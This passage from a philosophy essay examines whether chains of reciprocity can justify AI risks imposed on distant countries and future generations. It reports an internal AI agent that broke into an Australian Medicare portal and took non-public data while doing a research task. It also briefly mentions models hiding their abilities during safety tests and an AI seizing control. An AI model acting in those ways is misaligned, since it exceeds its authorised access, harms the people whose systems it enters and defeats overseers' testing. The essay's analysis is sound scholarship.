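The strength of the second objection depends on whether equality applies to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. On average, the gamble leaves later people with 142.5, more than the 100 they would otherwise inherit. But if we care most about how badly anyone's life might go, even a 1 percent chance of ruin looks unacceptable. Taken strictly, that view would also forbid a technology that carried the same risk but was the only way to prevent a famine now. The starving are also among the worst off, so an egalitarian would have to weigh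 their certain deaths against the possible ruin of everyone born later.

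## Applying the test to people in distant countries

Unlike people born in 2200, people facing a famine today can object to what we do to them, and we can compensate them for it. Chains of reciprocity were meant for people who cannot deal with us directly, so it is not obvious why we would need one here. But people in distant countries often lack the power to impose a comparable risk on us, or a share in what we gain. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test because a handful of companies make most of the decisions about the strongest systems, and the effects reach people almost everywhere.

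### Distance in space and distance in time

Gosseries (2015), in *Les générations, le fleuve et l’océan*, compares generations with nations to find out what is peculiar to time. For this purpose he defines a generation as everyone born in the same period and a nation as everyone born in the same territory. People can leave the territory they were born in, but they cannot leave the years between their birth and their death. Someone who lives beside a dangerous factory may be able to move away, while someone born into a dangerous century has nowhere to go. (Moving is less useful against a danger that travels over the internet.)

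A generation can benefit people in the remote future only if the next generation passes the benefits on. People alive today can usually reach each other without relying on an intermediary. If a company expects its benefits to reach Mozambique through a long chain of trade, we can therefore ask why it doesn't deliver some of them directly.

Gosseries compares time to a river. Quebec City lies upstream of Rimouski on the St Lawrence, so it can pollute Rimouski's water but not vice versa. Rimouski could still stop ships from sailing up to Quebec City. People in distant countries who can't return a risk may likewise have another way to retaliate, but remote generations do not.

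These differences weaken the descending model as an account of what we owe distant contemporaries. Gosseries points out that indirect reciprocity depends on the fact that we cannot repay earlier generations. If B could repay A, the theory would give B no reason to direct the repayment to C. Among living people, B usually can repay A, so a defender of the chain has to explain why C should receive anything, or show that the chain eventually leads back to A.

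### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) separate three roles in any risk: deciding on it, gaining from it and being exposed to it. A mountaineer who climbs alone for pleasure has all three roles. When one party decides and gains while another is exposed, the decision-maker has less reason to be careful.

The philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm applied the idea of domination to risk. People who impose a risk dominate those exposed to it if the exposed depend on them, have less power and cannot limit or control the decision. In one example, a company tests driverless taxis in a suburb. Passengers depend on the company, but they chose to ride and can hold it to account. Pedestrians did not choose to be exposed, and beyond relying on traffic law, they can only campaign for a ban.

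An incident in June 2026 shows how this can happen across a border. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had asked an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. On 19 June it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

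OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tips, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

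A risk can be unfair even if no harm follows, so the small amount of damage doesn't settle whether this one was fair. OpenAI decided how to run the agent and stood to gain from what it learned. Australians were exposed to the risk and had no way of knowing it until September. Many of them use OpenAI's products and may benefit from better ones, but this doesn't give them a say in how the company trains its agents.

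Douglas and colleagues think that a decision-maker's ethical responsibilities can stop dependence from turning into domination. That seems right only if somebody else can enforce those responsibilities. They adopt a definition on which power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside. A company that conscientiously follows its own safety policy, but could drop it at any time, still has arbitrary power over the people it endangers. Australia had laws, but it is unclear how effective they were. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese gave no direct answer.

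AI also affects distant people through prices. The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $682 in 2027, 16.5 percent more than in 2026 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. Long-term contracts and orders for AI infrastructure already take about half of available memory production capacity (InternetUA, *Смартфони знову подорожчають*, 2026). The cheapest phones are affected most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC forecasts about 180 million for 2027 (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026).

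Some of this fall comes from phones moving into a higher price bracket, since a phone that used to cost $190 may now cost $220. But IDC's percentages imply that total shipments will drop from about 1,270 million to 953 million over the same two years. Shipments of phones above $200 would rise by only about 40 million while shipments of cheaper ones fall by about 350 million, so most of the lost cheap phones would not be replaced by more expensive ones.

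The higher prices that IDC forecasts are a cost rather than a risk, because people would pay them even if nothing went wrong. The forecast itself may be wrong. The table lists this case alongside the others.

| Case | Who decides | Who gains | Who is exposed or pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi passenger | Taxi company | Passenger and company | Passenger |
| Pedestrian | Taxi company | Company and passengers | Pedestrian |
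| Medicare breach | OpenAI | OpenAI, and perhaps its users | Australians |
| Dearer phones | Chip makers and their largest customers | The same firms, and users of AI | Buyers of cheap phones |

We don't normally think that people who outbid others for a scarce good have wronged them, so the price of phones may involve no injustice by itself. The price still matters to the argument from mutual risk, because one premise of that argument is that the people exposed to the risk also gain. Someone who can no longer afford a phone has lost one of the easiest ways to gain from AI.

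### A loop of exchange

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used the term "generalised exchange" for systems in which A gives to B, B gives to C and C gives to A. His main examples were marriages between clans, where each clan gave brides to one clan and received them from another. Nobody repays the party that gave to them, but everybody gives and receives. Hansson's two factories also form a loop. Generalised reciprocity has a similar name to generalised exchange, but what people give need not come back to them.

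Suppose a developer in country A supplies an AI model to a software firm in country B. The firm sells cheap diagnostic tools to clinics in country C. Mines in country C supply copper for the developer's data centres. The developer's work also endangers people in all three countries. The figures in the table below are invented, and the average loss is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability.

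| Country | Gain from the network | Average loss from the risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The loop closes, and the three countries together gain 65. But C would be better off outside the network, so it has no reason to accept the risk. Justifying the risk by a loop requires showing at least that the benefits reach C, that they outweigh the danger to C, and that the network could not provide them without the danger. The last condition is needed for cases like the bicycle with bad brakes. If the developer could remove the danger for 1, C's cheap clinics would not excuse leaving it in place.

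One could check the benefits with trade statistics, local prices and the clinics' records of how they use the tools. It is harder to estimate what C would have without the network. C might buy similar tools elsewhere, in which case the loop adds much less than 3. Hansson's criterion requires a benefit for the person exposed, not for her country, and national figures can hide large differences between people. A mine owner in C may gain a great deal while a villager with no clinic nearby gains nothing.

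Treating trade as reciprocity has another difficulty. Clans in a marriage system follow a rule about who gives to whom, and each gives on the understanding that it will receive from another clan in turn. A copper miner sells copper for money. If the price was fair, the payment covers only the copper, so the buyer can't also count it as compensation for the risk. A defender could answer that the miner's country still gains from trade, and that a fair system for sharing risks should count every gain. I think this is correct, but then the size of C's share makes the risk acceptable, whether or not the benefits travelled in a circle.

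### Debts for what went into AI

People in many countries contribute to AI without working for the companies that develop it. Douglas and colleagues' list of an AI system's stakeholders includes the workers who label training data and the people whose personal data it contains. Miners supply metals, and researchers and writers produced the texts that language models learn from. These contributions may create a debt, and a defender of chain reciprocity might hope that developers can discharge it by passing benefits on to the world.

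This argument works only if the contributors received less than they were due and the people who benefit include those exposed to the risk. One could check the first condition by comparing data workers' contracts and wages with those for similar work, and tracing where training data and metals came from.

Evidence of underpayment would make the developer's position worse. Suppose a woman labels images for the developer at $2 an hour when a fair wage would be $5. After a thousand hours, the developer owes her $3,000. It can't settle this debt by making a useful product for somebody else, because she is alive and it could pay her. The debt certainly doesn't permit the developer to endanger her. If it had paid her in full, it would owe her nothing for the work, but it still wouldn't be entitled to endanger her.

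Published knowledge is a better case for indirect reciprocity. Many of the people whose writing AI systems learn from are dead, and nobody could work out what each of the others contributed. Developers are much like a generation in the descending model here, and it is reasonable to think they owe the public something in return, such as cheap access or published research. But a duty to share benefits would not give them permission to impose risks.

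The size of a person's claim also can't depend on how much she contributed, because then the people with the least would get the least. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, note that AI training and testing data underrepresent people in low- and middle-income countries. According to a 2018 World Economic Forum report they cite, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique generated none. Yet a Mozambican family may be as exposed to a cyberattack on its hospital as an American family is. If developers owed people only for their data, they would owe the Mozambican family nothing, and its claim to safety would have to rest on something else. Gosseries's example of a disabled person who has a claim without contributing raises the same problem.

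### A promise that the benefits will spread

Perhaps distant people have gained little so far but will gain a great deal later. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach, Albanese said AI could bring breakthroughs in health and science, and that "we want to seize the benefit whilst mitigating the risks". He was speaking for people his government represents, whereas a developer who makes the same argument about people in other countries is promising them something in return for a danger they already face.

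Such a promise could justify a risk only if the benefits are large enough, arrive while the exposed people can still use them, and would not have come anyway from a safer source. Somebody must also be answerable if the benefits don't arrive. Suppose the danger causes people in C an average loss of 1 unit a year, and a developer promises them benefits worth 12 units after ten years. By then their average loss will total 10 units, but if the developer has a 75 percent chance of delivering, the promise is worth only 9. Compensating them with 1 unit a year from the start would at least cover the average loss as it built up.

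The obvious figure to check is how many people in each country use AI. Internet access sets an upper limit on direct use, and in 2018 about 90 percent of people in Mozambique had none. Access has probably improved since then, but the forecast for cheap phones is a reason to doubt that it will keep improving quickly. Investment in AI is contributing to a memory shortage that IDC does not expect to ease before the second half of 2028. This makes it harder, at least for a few years, for poorer people to get the devices they would need to use AI.

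The number of users can also understate the benefits. Jecker and colleagues mention two antibiotics found with the help of AI, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, which can kill some bacteria that resist older drugs. If such a drug reached a rural clinic, it could save someone who had never used a computer. To find out whether these benefits are spreading, we would need to know which medicines clinics stock, what patients pay and whether fewer of them die. On the other hand, a person may use a chatbot every day without gaining enough to make up for the danger.

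Jecker and colleagues argue for sharing the risks and benefits of AI fairly, with special attention to groups that have lost out in the past. A promise to do this would be much more credible if it were binding. For example, a developer could set aside money for clinics before releasing a model, and lose the money if it missed an agreed date. The more a promise resembles such a contract, the less it needs a chain of reciprocity to support it.

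### Paying people or giving them a vote

For large risks, chains of reciprocity would be mostly unnecessary if developers could pay the people they endanger, or if those people could vote on the risk. A government that can identify the developer and the people exposed has a more direct way to make the risk fair than tracing benefits around the world.

Payment after the event has limits, though. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1,000 billion, and the developer has $50 billion. The developer could afford the average loss of $10 billion, but if the disaster happened, victims would get at most 5 percent of their losses. An insurance pool that collected money in advance could cover more. No pool could compensate the dead, and a payment that people exposed to the risk have no chance to refuse may still leave them dominated.

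A vote would address domination more directly. Gosseries discusses the principle that people should have a say in proportion to how much a decision may affect them. On the St Lawrence, Rimouski would get extra votes or even a veto over water quality, and Quebec would get similar protection over shipping. Suppose A has 100 people who each face an average loss of 1, and C has 40 who each face an average loss of 5. A wins 100 to 40 if each person has one vote, but C wins 200 to 100 if votes are proportional to average loss.

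The result depends on what counts as being affected. If gains count as well as harms, and each person in A also stands to gain 50 while each person in C stands to gain only 3, A has 5,100 votes to C's 320. To protect the people exposed to the risk, the rule must give harms priority over gains, and justifying that priority requires an argument about what people may do to one another. Gosseries accepts that "affected" needs a definition, and that who is affected may depend on who makes the decision. He also worries that giving later generations more votes might give more power to the rich, since later people may be richer. This worry is usually smaller between countries, because the people with least control over a risk are often poor.

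Nothing like this vote exists for AI. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country appeared. Australia has had to respond after an OpenAI bot breached its health system. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that an OpenAI executive apologised to members of Australia's parliament. The government plans a regulator that could impose heavy penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach also brought more scrutiny to approvals for data centres. AI companies want to build data centres in Australia, which gives it something like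 Rimouski's power over shipping, but a poor country where nobody plans to build one has much less to withhold.

That difference in power is a reason to give poorer countries a vote or a right to compensation. It doesn't make a chain of reciprocity a better substitute, because a country that can't demand payment also can't demand that benefits reach it through two or three other countries.

Payments and votes may be impractical for small, widespread risks. Negotiating with every country over each minor software update would probably cost more than the damage the updates might cause. For such risks, a network of exchange may be the best justification available, much as it is for ordinary driving, provided that each group gains more than it risks. In the example above, C falls short by 2, and A, with a net gain of 49, could easily pay C the difference.

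## Applying the test to AI risk and future generations

Defenders of chain reciprocity need it most when justifying AI risks to future generations. Someone born in 2150 can't ask us for anything, unlike a country that loses 2 from a network of AI trade, which can ask for the difference. If AI kills everyone before then, she will never exist.

### The case for going ahead

The following argument applies the descending model to AI. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below defends it in this form.

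1. AI developers, like the rest of us, inherited science, computers and wealth from earlier generations.
2. We can't repay those generations, so we owe our successors at least as much as we received.
3. Advanced AI could multiply what we hand on, by curing diseases, speeding up research and protecting people from other dangers.
4. Earlier generations took risks to build what we inherited, and we gained from those risks.
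5. So we may expose later people to the risks of AI as part of what we pass on.

Even if all four premises are true, the debt counts against the gamble. If we inherited 100, we owe 100, and we may be able to pay that without advanced AI by looking after what we have. Anything AI adds would be a gift, which the descending model permits but never requires. A man who owes his niece £10,000 may not gamble it at a casino in the hope of giving her £50,000, because his generous intentions won't replace the money if he loses.

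The precedents in premise 4 don't help much either. One of them is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. The mathematician Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the problem and found this very unlikely. Their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", but the project went ahead. Häggström finds a similar caution in OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. The company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that these risks needed further research, and released it.

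Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge of the Trinity test in 1945 did not know this. Our survival is therefore poor evidence that they were justified in taking the risk.

### Is the danger larger than the one we inherited?

A defender of imposing AI risk can answer that the inheritance we owe future generations is at risk even without AI. If war or disease is likely to destroy it, AI may be the best way to pass it on. To judge this answer, we need to know how much danger we inherited.

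The philosopher Toby Ord studies risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice* (2020), he reasons that natural risks must be small because our species has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. The chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion if the risk were 1 in 100 per century, and about 14 percent if it were 1 in 1,000. Ord concludes that natural risk is below about 1 in 1,000 per century, and that total risk has been substantially higher since people built nuclear weapons.

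Some people who work on AI think its risk is far above the natural level. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk that AI ends in disaster for humanity at 10 to 25 percent. This is one executive's estimate, not a measurement. A 10 percent risk of extinction within a decade, assumed here for comparison, would be about a thousand times Ord's upper limit for natural risk. The hazard test forbids handing on a greater chance of serious loss than one inherited, so AI would fail it even if the true risk were much lower than 10 percent.

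The comparison is closer if we include nuclear weapons. At Rendall's figure of 1 percent a year for the Cold War, the chance of a nuclear war within a decade would also be about 10 percent. But Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war. AI therefore looks much worse than our inherited dangers if "serious loss" means extinction, but not so different if it includes a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

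AI might also reduce the other dangers. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that shared our aims could help avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Some invented figures can illustrate what this would imply. Without superintelligence, each generation faces a 5 percent chance of a collapse that ends the chain. Launching it carries a one-time 10 percent risk, but cuts the danger to 1 percent per generation if all goes well. If we wait one generation, safety research lowers the launch risk to 2 percent.

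| Policy | Chain survives 1 generation | Survives 3 generations | Survives 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| Launch now | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Wait one generation, then launch | 95% | 91% | 85% |

From the third generation on, people do better if AI is launched now than if it is never launched. This is the best version of the chain argument, because the gamble protects what the present generation owes later ones instead of adding a benefit beyond what it owes. But the argument also supports waiting, as long as a generation of research would bring the launch risk below about 6 percent. If the risk would stay above that, later people would do better with an early launch.

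The people who lose by waiting are alive now. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Over thirty years that is almost two billion deaths, some of which an early launch might prevent. The descending model gives no reason to prioritise people alive now when deciding what we owe our successors, though the living may have strong claims of their own.

### Who owes the debt?

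In the descending model, a generation is a single party that inherits, decides and hands on. But in AI, a few companies make the main decisions about a world that some eight billion people inherited. Suppose eight siblings must pass their parents' farm on to all their children, and one of them stakes the whole farm on a bet that could double its value. She can't defend herself by saying that all eight together might have been entitled to place the bet. It also isn't much of an excuse that one of her brothers was about to place it.

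People in her position also have weak reasons to stop. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a developer who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her newest model is the one that threatens humanity. Calling off the project would badly damage her career. If it ended her career, stopping would seem worthwhile only if she valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. Grace points out that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so someone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is best for society. A threat from later generations wouldn't restrain her either, since in the extension of Arrhenius's game the chain held until the risk of ruin passed 5/6.

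Judging each decision separately also hides the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of human extinction that a person would accept from AI. He put his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Ten companies that each released one such model would create a combined risk of about 18 percent, although each could say it had kept within the limit.

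Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers must show that it is small before they release a model, though he doesn't state his own limit on acceptable risk. He also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

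If the debt belongs to a whole generation, somebody has to limit the combined risk. Companies set limits for themselves, but Häggström doubts that these are enough. Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, whether the company could release a model depended on tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model may meet in use, and that a clever enough model could hide its abilities during testing. He calls for strict regulation, first in the United States and then through binding international agreements.

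Such an agreement would have to cover every company able to build these systems. In Hauser's experiments, a vote that bound only three of the five players barely protected the shared pool. Someone would also have to decide how much risk the agreement should allow.

Häggström thinks the public should decide whether to take the risk. He compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike Altman, the driver asks his passengers. Häggström accepts that giving all eight billion people a veto would prohibit almost any large project, so he asks instead for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk. This would answer much of distant contemporaries' complaint about decisions made without them, but even a unanimous vote could not include people born later.

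### Longer lives for people now alive

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed case for accepting a high risk, and it doesn't rely on reciprocity. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases average life expectancy when

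(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

When people can choose the date, Bostrom finds that under many of his assumptions it is best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. He denies that the analysis implies particular policies, and his opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that other important factors affect which timeline would be best overall.

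The main omission is later generations. Bostrom considers only existing people, though he notes that his 2003 work showed that if possible people count too, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk to humanity's future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to this choice of topic. He fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice whatever Bostrom says about their limits. Bostrom states the restriction in his title, so the omission isn't an error in the calculation. But nobody can use the 97 percent figure to show that the gamble is fair to people born later.

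Häggström also argues that the restriction misrepresents what living people care about. Bostrom allows that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks that young people's concern for their elders roughly balances this. Häggström replies that he cares about generations not yet born, and that the analysis leaves this preference out. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

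Another problem with the surgery comparison is that the patients differ. Suppose AI would add 20 years to every life. By Bostrom's arithmetic, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, but someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent. A 40 percent risk would be worth taking for the first person but not the second, and neither can have the operation alone. Some readers also objected that the simple model would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain if the remaining 3 percent each gained 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 to 42 years, but most of us would think the people killed had been wronged.

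The extra years in longer lives do not count as something passed on, because the living use them up, like the part of the 130 that a generation may consume under the descending model. The medical knowledge would count, because later people could use it too. At the 97 percent limit, though, there would be only a 3 percent chance that anyone was left to inherit it.

If people lived for 1,400 years, many of us would still be alive in 2200, and people born then could help or punish us directly. This would largely remove the non-reciprocity problem, which is a point in Bostrom's favour. But it would happen only if the gamble succeeded, so it can't be part of the reason we were entitled to take it.

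### Extinction and the missing recipient

Theories that base a generation's duty to its successors on the successors' own claim have trouble saying what is wrong with extinction beyond the harm to people alive when it happens. If a generation owes its successors 100 and leaves them 60, they are short by 40, but if it has no successors, nobody is short of anything. Similarly, a man who promises to leave his house to any children he may have doesn't break his promise by remaining childless.

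An AI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people, and we don't need a theory of reciprocity to see that. To find out whether extinction involves any additional wrong, philosophers imagine cases in which humanity dies out without anyone being killed.

| Outcome | Does it harm living people? | Do later people exist who could complain? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | No |
| Everyone freely decides to have no children | Not necessarily | No |
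| AI leaves survivors in a permanently worse world | Probably | Yes |

According to *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that preventing the births of people who would have had good lives does not make extinction wrong. Behind such views is the familiar slogan that we have reason to make people happy, but not to make happy people. The philosopher Owen Clifton mentions this objection in an abstract published by Queen's University, along with another problem for simply maximizing total happiness. A vast dystopia might contain more happiness than a smaller utopia, yet only losing the utopia seems terrible.

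A debt to the past doesn't disappear when there are no recipients. If B owes A and can repay the debt only by giving to C, B defaults by making sure that C never exists. The descending model therefore has an advantage over theories based only on what future people can claim. But this advantage depends on obligations to the dead, which Gosseries thought a liberal state could not rely on.

Ord makes a chain-reciprocity argument in *The Precipice*. He draws on Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Earlier generations began projects that no single generation could finish, such as understanding nature and building a just society. When Ord's daughter was born, he realised how much his parents had done for him and apologised for being unable to repay them. They told him that children pass such debts on rather than paying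 them back. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, he compares an existential catastrophe to dropping a baton, and concludes that neglecting the risk might wrong "not only the people of the future, but the people of the past". He offers this as a supplementary argument because he finds the value of present and future lives more convincing.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard developed the idea in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019). They argue that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong the forebears who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people would say Jeff wronged Michael, although Michael asked for nothing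 in return.

Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). One of her objections is that we can't betray the trust of people with whom we never made an agreement. If I give my neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will save it for their children's education, she thinks they betray no trust by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that a sacrifice can create reasons without an agreement. In their view, the neighbours do betray a trust, but they may be justified because using the money as I hoped would require a sacrifice of their own. They also hold that nobody can owe a greater sacrifice than the one the benefactor made.

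The liver example is persuasive, but it is more useful against deliberate extinction than against a gamble. Suppose Jeff is offered a second operation that carries a 10 percent risk of death but would probably give him forty more healthy years. If he accepts and dies during the operation, we wouldn't say he squandered Michael's gift. An AI developer could likewise claim to be making the most of what earlier scientists gave up. Kaczmarek and Beard say that it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile, which seems to favour a gamble with a large enough prize. To resist this, one has to add that people who receive a gift meant for posterity hold it in trust. Jeff risks only his own life, whereas a developer also risks what earlier scientists meant for others.

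The debt may rest partly on the sacrifices of living people, which Kaczmarek and Beard's account also covers. Many of the people who made sacrifices are still alive when others impose a risk. A retired nurse who spent forty years vaccinating children can object today to a risk to the world those children will inherit. A neutral state can take her objection seriously without deciding whether the dead have interests. But this smaller debt covers only what living people gave up, not the work of the hundreds of generations before them.

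In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off valuable cultural development, with science as the main example. This explanation does not rely on a debt. Knutzen also rejects Ord's further argument that we have reason to survive so that we can make amends for past injustices. On Knutzen's view, injustice gives us a reason to make amends if humanity continues, but not a reason to continue. Ord's argument seems weak, since people would not have children merely so that someone could apologise for the past.

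AI complicates the appeal to science, because machines that replaced us might carry on the research. Ord allows that digital beings could be humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil its potential. A defender of the chain would then have to explain why an AI that took over by force could not be the next recipient. One answer is that seizing an inheritance does not make an AI the rightful heir, even if it uses the inheritance well.

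### When people survive but live in a damaged world

An AI catastrophe might leave people alive in a ruined economy, or under a government that uses AI to make resistance impossible. These people could complain, so the difficulty is now the nonidentity problem rather than a missing recipient. Suppose a company launches a powerful AI system in 2030 that leaves the world of 2150 much poorer and more dangerous, though people's lives are still worth living.

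By then, practically everyone alive exists only because of the launch, so it has not made any of them worse off. If an act can wrong a person only by making her worse off, the launch wronged none of them.

Most people reject that conclusion, and the natural way to resist it is to hold that an act can wrong a person without making her worse off. Kaczmarek and Beard give a reason to think so. During the Cold War, the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov helped prevent the firing of nuclear weapons. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they can't say that these men made them better off. They are still grateful, and their gratitude seems appropriate. Kaczmarek and Beard infer that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than the alternative.

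Finneron-Burns thinks their case against extinction relies on such benefits without supporting them. Even if they are right, the idea helps the woman born in 2150 little. Her life is worth living, so on this view the launch was good for her. It would have harmed her only if her life were so miserable that existing was bad for her.

The descending model handles her case better because it measures what she receives against what we inherited. If we inherited 100 and left 60, her generation is 40 short, whoever its members are. One can object that she could never have received the missing 40, since she would not exist if we had left it. But a mayor whose predecessor looted the town's treasury can complain that the money is missing, even if she was elected only because of the resulting scandal, because the town was entitled to the money whoever became mayor. A fixed standard of a decent life would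 avoid the nonidentity problem in the same way, so this is an advantage over theories that compare outcomes person by person, but not over every rival.

Ord thinks the puzzles about extinction make little practical difference, because almost anything that could cause extinction could also cause a collapse with survivors. This is plausible for nuclear war. If a policy created a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of permanent ruin, the claims of the people who might survive would already be a strong reason to reject it. Ord's point is less certain for AI, since a system capable of killing almost everyone might also be able to find and kill the survivors. The more likely extinction is compared with ruin, the more the objection on behalf of later generations depends on the contested debt to the past or on the value of humanity's continued existence.
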